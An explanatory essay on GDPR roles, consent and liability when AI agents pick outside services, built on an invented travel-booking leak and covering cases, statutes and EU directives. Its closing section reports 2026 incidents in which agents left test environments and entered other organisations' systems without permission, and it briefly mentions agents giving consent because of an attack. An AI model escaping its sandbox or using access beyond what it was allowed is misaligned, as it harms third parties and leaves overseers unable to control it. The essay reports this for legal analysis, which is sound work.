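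An agent may also click "Accept" when a website asks visitors to accept terms or consent to tracking before showing a page. The AEPD warns that an agent could, by mistake or because of an attack, give consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf in exchange for access to a service. The agent could also create a new relationship between the user and a controller the user has never heard of. The AEPD considers such relationships potentially legitimate, provided that the user is not mistaken about whom they are dealing with and the agent cannot give consent automatically without some control.

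Suppose the box on the translator's page reads, "I agree that you may use my texts to improve your service." The agent's click is poor evidence that Eva Lind agreed, because she saw neither the box nor the name of the service. Under the GDPR, consent must be informed and come from the person the data concern, and for health data it must also be explicit. The ICO doubts that explicit consent will be easy to obtain for agents unless people have a genuine choice, for example because the service also works without the sensitive data. It adds that complex data flows make it harder to remove information after someone withdraws consent.

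The runtime can treat accepting terms as a separate type of action. It could block clicks on consent boxes, reject optional tracking by default, and hold any terms about data use until a person has read them. This is easier with a service that agents call through a defined tool than with a website, where the software handles an "Accept" button like any other button.

### Whether the categories fit open-ended agents

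Some lawyers think the law's categories are the problem. In *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (September 2026), professors Mark Fenwick and Timo Minssen and Paulius Jurcys, a lawyer at the online marketplace Vinted, described a "profound and growing mismatch" between autonomous machines and existing legal frameworks. They argue that the line between personal and non-personal data breaks down when an AI system draws on so much context. They also argue that consent and purpose limitation, the rule that organisations collect data for specified purposes, stop working when nobody can determine in advance what an agent will set out to do.

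Both points affect the roles of controller and processor, although neither is aimed at them. In the AEPD's list, a translator's role depends on whether it receives personal data or can link the text to a user. The text "One guest needs gluten-free meals" contains no name, but if the translator also knows which company sent it, on which day, and that it is meant for a hotel in Lisbon, it may be able to work out who the guest is. Its role then depends on what else it knows, which the travel company can hardly find out.

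The objection about purposes affects the other half of the test, because a controller is whoever decides the purposes. "Book a trip to this meeting" is a purpose that a company can write down, and translating the diet note arguably serves it. But an agent told to "look after our travelling staff" might look up the illness, compare insurance policies and write to a clinic, even though nobody at the company meaningfully decided on any of these purposes.

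The regulators reply that the duties stay the same. In its November report on online advertising, the ICO found that agents create no new data protection requirements there, though they can change how organisations need to understand and apply the existing ones. An organisation cannot transfer its responsibility by having an agent run the campaign. In January, the ICO had also warned against purposes so broad that they cover every possible operation. On this view, a company that tells its agent to "look after our travelling staff" has not specified a purpose and needs to give a narrower instruction. The AEPD similarly warns that merely mentioning agents can create a "technological fog".

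This reply settles who is responsible for the data. If the categories stopped applying whenever software became unpredictable, a company could escape its duties by buying less predictable software. It answers Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen less well on whether anyone can meet those duties with a truly open-ended agent. Telling a company to narrow the purpose amounts to telling it not to use such an agent for personal data, or to use it for far less than its makers advertise. The regulators may well be right to demand this, but the categories then fit because organisations have restricted the agent to match them.

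The travel agent loses little because its purpose is narrow, its usual recipients are known, and a short list of translators covers most trips. The objection is much harder to answer for a general assistant with access to everything its user owns.

### The ICO's questions about accountability

In its January report, the ICO addresses the same problem by focusing on what an organisation must be able to explain. It asks organisations to weigh performance against accountability, and notes that as systems grow, it may become hard to understand what data they use and how and where they make decisions. Its example is an organisation that replaces one agent with several specialised ones to get more accurate results. The added tool calls may be opaque and the sequence of steps unplanned, so people have less chance of learning how, where and why the organisation uses their information.

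An organisation needs answers to these questions before it can assign any roles. Suppose the travel company splits its agent into three from different suppliers, one to read calendars, one to write to hotels and one to arrange translations. If it cannot say which of them added the diagnosis to the text, it doesn't know which supplier processed health data, whether that supplier acted on instructions, or whose list of sub-processors to consult. The ICO requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, if deploying agents is likely to create a high risk. A company could use the assessment to map the data flows and enter a role for each recipient, and the analysis would be unfinished if a recipient were listed only as "whichever service the agent finds".

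The answers are harder still if no employer is involved. If Eva Lind books a holiday with her own AI assistant, she is unlikely to know how to write policies for it or investigate when it goes wrong. The ICO considers it unsuitable to leave this work to the public. It expects suppliers to practise good governance before they sell an agent and to make sure that the agent suits their customers and the tasks those customers give it. The ICO also says that identifying one or more controllers is essential for the controls on an agent to work. For a holiday booking, the supplier that decides which services the assistant can reach is an obvious candidate for controller, at least for that decision.

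## Responsibility and liability when an agent chose the service

Suppose in January an intruder breaks into the translation service that the travel agent found in the registry and publishes the texts stored there. One of them reads "Eva Lind has coeliac disease". People at the travel company disagree about who is responsible. One blames the intruder, another blames the agent, and the data protection officer says the company is responsible. They may all be right, because "responsible" has at least four senses.

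- A party or thing is causally responsible if it helped to bring the harm about. The intruder, the service's weak security and the agent's choice all did.
- A party has a duty to prevent the harm if its role requires it to take care, as the translation service must protect the texts it stores.
- A party is accountable if it has to explain what happened to someone entitled to ask, such as Eva Lind or a regulator.
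- A party is liable if it has to pay compensation or a penalty.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), although his list included mental capacity and had no separate entry for giving an account.

Someone or something is often responsible in one of these senses but not in the others. A storm causes damage without having any duties. An insurer pays for a fire that it neither caused nor had to prevent. A minister may have to answer to parliament for the mistake of an official the minister never met. The agent is responsible only in the causal sense. It has no legal duties, the reason it states for a call is just more model output, and it owns nothing to pay with. Even if Eva Lind knows that the agent did it, she may therefore still not know who owes her an explanation or money.

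### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can be held responsible for what some machines do.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody controlled the agent's choice of translator, and nobody could have foreseen it.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for the choice.

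Matthias wrote about machines that change their own behaviour as they operate, so that even their makers cannot predict it. He argued that society must either give up such machines or accept the responsibility gap. The travel agent's model probably doesn't retrain itself between trips, but its choices are about as hard to predict because they depend on registry entries and messages that nobody at the company has read.

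Whether the second premise is true depends on how narrowly one describes the event. Anyone who connects an agent to an open registry can foresee that it will sooner or later send personal data to a service nobody has assessed, even if nobody could have foreseen that it would pick this translator on this morning.

People also controlled the decisions that made the disclosure possible. Managers chose to deploy the agent, someone gave it access to both the registry search and the calendar notes, and someone decided which calls to check and record. The AEPD advises organisations to treat failures as certain once their processing is complex enough, and to plan for them. An organisation that follows this advice will find it hard to argue later that a failure was unforeseeable.

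The first premise is also doubtful for some senses of the word. It fits blame well, but a company may have to account for a disclosure it did not foresee, and some laws make a party pay even when it was not at fault.

This answer has weaknesses, because deploying an agent is not enough to make someone blameworthy. If it were, everyone who uses a tool would be to blame for whatever it does. The decision must also have been a bad one, given what people knew at the time. A company could use an allowlist, keep names out of the texts and check the translator's security, and still lose data through a flaw nobody had discovered. It would have made the same kinds of decisions and made them well. It might still have to pay, but it is hard to say what it would have done wrong. Matthias's gap therefore sometimes exists for blame. It also exists after many ordinary accidents, which makes it less alarming,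 though people may find it harder to accept when the cause looks like a decision.

Responsibility is harder to assign when many people each make a small, defensible decision. For example, a supplier leaves registry search on by default, an administrator does not turn it off, and a department head approves the agent for "travel bookings". Each can blame the others. A small firm that buys an agent without a list of its tools can also foresee much less than the supplier can. That is a reason to hold the supplier responsible, but someone then has to prove what the supplier knew.

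### The supervisor who takes the blame

When responsibility is unclear, it often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes this pattern. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish applies the term to a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' errors than on the design of the equipment they relied on.

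Eva Lind could end up in the same position. If she had clicked "yes" on the agent's prompt "Allow `quick_translate`?", the company could say that she approved the disclosure, although the prompt contained too little information to give her any real control over it.

The AEPD lists "shift all responsibility to the user or human supervision" among the threats that agents pose to data protection. It describes the temptation to blame the supervisor after a failure for problems in the design of the process or in how the organisation runs it. Users and supervisors should have clearly assigned, limited responsibilities, which cannot replace the controller's own care in designing the processing and selecting the agent.

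Elish's term "crumple zone" covers only blame that belongs elsewhere, so it does not apply to every supervisor who is blamed. If a travel coordinator sees the full text, a warning that nobody has assessed the service and a button for the contracted translator, then overrides the warning to save five minutes, it is fair to blame the coordinator. A useful test is whether another careful person with the same screen and time would have stopped the call.

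### Contracts made by software

Outside data protection law, the best-settled point is that software can bind the party that uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has no force in a country until that country enacts it, attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to perform them, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The EU has no general rule on this, so national contract law applies.

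If the travel agent books a suite for €4,000 when Eva Lind needed a room for €400, the company therefore starts with a weak case. Under the model law, the hotel could not rely on the booking if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew or should have known this. But a hotel that sells suites every day probably has no reason to suspect a mistake.

*Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's highest court in 2020, shows how difficult it is to undo mistaken trades made by software. After a fault on Quoine's currency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold the cryptocurrency ether at about 250 times its market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake. Because the programs were deterministic, meaning that they always give the same output for the same input, the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when writing the program.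 It found no improper knowledge and held Quoine to the trades. An agent built on a language model is not deterministic in this way, and nobody specified in advance what it would do in such a case, so it remains open whose knowledge counts.

Liability for the leak also depends on contract law. When the agent signed up for the translation service, it may have accepted terms that cap the service's liability at the fees paid, which is zero if the service was free.

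### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An organisation is also responsible for what its software tells people. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada didn't allow applications after the trip, and said so on another page of its website. It refused Moffatt a refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot.

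The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this in February 2024. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

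The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The facts were also simple, since Air Canada's own chatbot made a false statement to an Air Canada customer. By the same reasoning, the travel company would be responsible for false statements its agent makes to the hotel. But the tribunal did not have to decide whether a company is responsible for an outside service that its software chose.

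### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has written the tribunal's main point into law. Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. The section, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It covers the whole chain, from the company that trained the model to the firm that lets it book trips.

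The statute removes one defence but does not create a new claim. A plaintiff must still prove a case under another law, such as California's general negligence rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *AB 316*, cites the negligence rule as existing law and notes that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may argue that others were at fault.

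This leaves part of Matthias's argument available in court. The travel company could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose the translator by itself, but it could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen this choice. How much difference the statute makes will depend on how precisely courts require the event to have been foreseeable. If it is enough that a company could foresee an agent with open search sending data to unsuitable services, the second defence will usually fail too.

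### Product liability in the EU

Under product liability law, an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defective product caused the damage. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product. It applies, through the member states' national laws, to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. If the supplier put the travel agent on the market before then, the older rules from 1985 apply, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those cover software.

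The directive does not help much with the leaked diet note. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. Under its recitals, which explain the rules, leaking data is distinct from corrupting it, and privacy infringements alone do not trigger liability. The travel company cannot claim for its own losses either, since only natural persons have a right to compensation.

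The directive would matter if the translation had been wrong instead of leaked. Suppose the service leaves out "free" from "gluten-free", the kitchen serves Eva Lind ordinary bread and she falls ill. Her illness is a personal injury, and she might claim against the agent's supplier as the manufacturer.

She could argue that the translation service was a component of the agent. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component within its control, which includes one that it authorised or consented to. If the supplier advertises an agent with a built-in translator, her argument is straightforward. If the agent found the translator in a registry, the supplier can rely on a recital under which a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. This gives suppliers an odd incentive to let their agents search for translators, because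 they may then avoid the liability they would take on by selecting translators carefully.

She could also argue that the agent itself was defective because it entrusted a medical need to an untested service. A court assessing a product's safety must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Accepting this argument would remove most of the incentive to leave the choice to the agent. It is the better reading of the rules, but they are too new for courts to have tested it on agents.

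Proof is often the main obstacle to a claim, and the directive gives records a direct legal effect. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as the log of tool calls. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a supplier that never kept a log may escape this presumption. But the court must also presume a defect or its causal link to the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A missing log could help the claimant show that proof is excessively difficult.

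A supplier cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce that liability. Developers who provide free, open-source tools outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a manufacturer that builds such a tool into a commercial agent can be liable for the tool's defects.

For harm that falls outside product liability and data protection law, the injured person generally has to prove fault or breach of contract under national law. The European Commission proposed common rules to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

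### Agreements with tool suppliers under the AI Act

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools, services or components used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Like the Act's other postponed rules for high-risk systems, this one will not apply before December 2027.

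The rule could cover an agent that ranks job applicants, though not the travel agent, which is probably not high-risk. If the ranking agent finds a translation service in a registry to read a foreign diploma, its provider has no written agreement with the service and could not have made one in time. Open discovery would then be very hard to reconcile with the Act. The words "used or integrated in" probably cover a service that the customer's agent finds after the sale, although a provider might argue that such a service is not part of the system it sold.

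The article exempts third parties that release tools, other than general-purpose AI models, to the public under a free and open-source licence. Many Model Context Protocol servers are open source, so their developers would not need such an agreement with the provider. The postmark-mcp case showed that free tools can do as much damage as paid ones.

### Who owes what for the leaked diet note

In the leak example, as before, the company bought the agent as a service, and the agent opened the translation account in the supplier's name. The supplier had delivered the agent with registry search switched on, and the company left it on.

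Eva Lind's claim for money rests mainly on Article 82 of the GDPR, which lets people claim compensation from a controller or processor for damage caused by an infringement, including non-material damage such as distress. The EU Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023) that an infringement alone is not enough, so she has to show that she suffered damage. It also held that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. In a later 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency (C-340/21), the Court accepted that a well-founded fear that personal data will be misused can count as non-material damage.

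The employer, as controller, owes her an explanation and probably compensation. It must report the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and it must tell her directly if the risk is high. It escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In *juris* (C-741/21, 2024), the Court held that a company could not meet this test just by arguing that someone under its authority had failed to follow its instructions. Blaming an agent that the employer configured itself is therefore unlikely to work either.

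The agent's supplier, as processor, is liable to Eva Lind only if it broke the rules for processors or acted outside the employer's lawful instructions. It broke those rules here, because its agent engaged another processor without authorisation. The supplier is also liable to the employer for that processor's failures. Its contract with the employer may cap what it owes the employer, but that cap does not limit Lind's claim, because she never signed the contract.

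The translation service had a duty to secure the texts. The Court held in the Bulgarian case that even appropriate measures can fail, so the intrusion does not prove that the service's security was inadequate. But whoever had to take the measures must prove that they were appropriate. The service also has to report the breach to its customer without undue delay. The service knows only the supplier's account, so the warning reaches the employer only if the supplier can trace that account to the right customer. If nobody reads the mailbox that the agent used to register, the warning may reach no one.

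Eva Lind owes nothing, because writing her diet in her own work calendar was ordinary. If a colleague had approved the call, Lind would still claim against the employer, and national employment law would determine whether the colleague owes the employer anything. German courts, for example, do not make employees pay for slight negligence at work and usually divide the loss between employer and employee if the negligence was ordinary.

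Every controller or processor liable for the same damage owes the injured person the full amount, so she does not have to work out their shares. In an invented example, a court awards her €3,000 and the employer pays. The employer can then recover the others' shares, perhaps €1,800 from the translation service and €600 from the supplier, though a court might divide the sum quite differently. If the service has gone out of business or nobody can find its operator, the remaining companies bear its share. They may also have to bear it when the service is solvent, if the agent accepted terms that cap the service's liability at zero.

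The employer's position depends heavily on which controls it had.

| Controls | What the employer can show | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist and log | It assessed the translator and had a contract; the leaked text contained no name | Little damage to claim for, and a good chance of placing the loss on the translator |
| Allowlist, no log | Only assessed services could receive texts, but not which words the agent sent | Cannot rule out that the name and diagnosis leaked; recourse under the contract |
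| Log, no allowlist | Exactly who received what, and when | Can warn her quickly and pursue the service, but the log proves the unlawful disclosure |
| Neither | Almost nothing | Cannot answer her, contain the leak or prove its own care |

An allowlist does not protect the employer if its agent sends a listed service more than the translation requires. A list in the supplier's contract helps the employer when the supplier's agent uses a service that isn't on it. In a Lithuanian case (C-683/21, 2023), the Court held that authorities can fine a controller for what its processor does, unless the processor acted in a way that the controller cannot reasonably be considered to have consented to. An employer that had prohibited unlisted services would have a strong argument against a fine. The employer in this example left the search on, which looks like consent.

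The row for a log without an allowlist suggests that a cynical company might prefer to keep no records, since records can prove a breach. The GDPR's accountability principle makes this risky once a dispute begins, but many leaks never lead to a dispute. Eva Lind has to connect the leaked sentence to her employer, and without a log, perhaps nobody can. Liability rules give companies a reason to keep good records only if people find out about leaks, so regulators also need to inspect companies that have had no complaints.

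### The 2026 enquiries into developers

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Nobody at either company had told the agents to do this, so the cases raise the same problem as the Lisbon booking on a much larger scale. Authorities have questioned the companies about how they set up and supervised the tests.

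Stan reported on 8 October that the ICO had made enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests models. The ICO was concerned about tests and deployments in which agents had bypassed protections or used unauthorised channels. It has not announced that anyone broke the law.

The European Commission's AI Office, which has had enforcement powers over the most capable models since 2 August, sent both companies formal requests for information. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests that the Commission has described publicly cover matters that people decide before an agent does anything: external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models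 run in environments they can't break out of.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December, citing Bloomberg's sources, that formal investigations may follow in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

It is uncertain whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover these tests. However, Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The Commission could argue that this duty would mean little if it did not cover work done before release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world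 conditions, but the Act's definition of such testing fits a planned trial better than an accidental escape.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the incident "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The complaint is a legal answer to Matthias, but so far it consists of allegations. According to Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for problems that other developers share, and that it had worked extensively to understand and correct such behaviour.

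A private lawsuit tests the ban on the autonomy defence. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September, seeking a court order against further unauthorised access. The group alleges that employees or officers caused the access knowingly or in "willful blindness" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even if the court applies the section, the group must still prove what people at OpenAI knew, because the computer crime law it invokes requires a knowing act.

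These cases offer little guidance on how to divide responsibility along a supply chain, because OpenAI and Anthropic built the agents, ran them and were supposed to supervise them. Nobody had to split it between a developer and a customer, so it remains unclear what the travel company could recover from a supplier that delivered the agent with registry search switched on.
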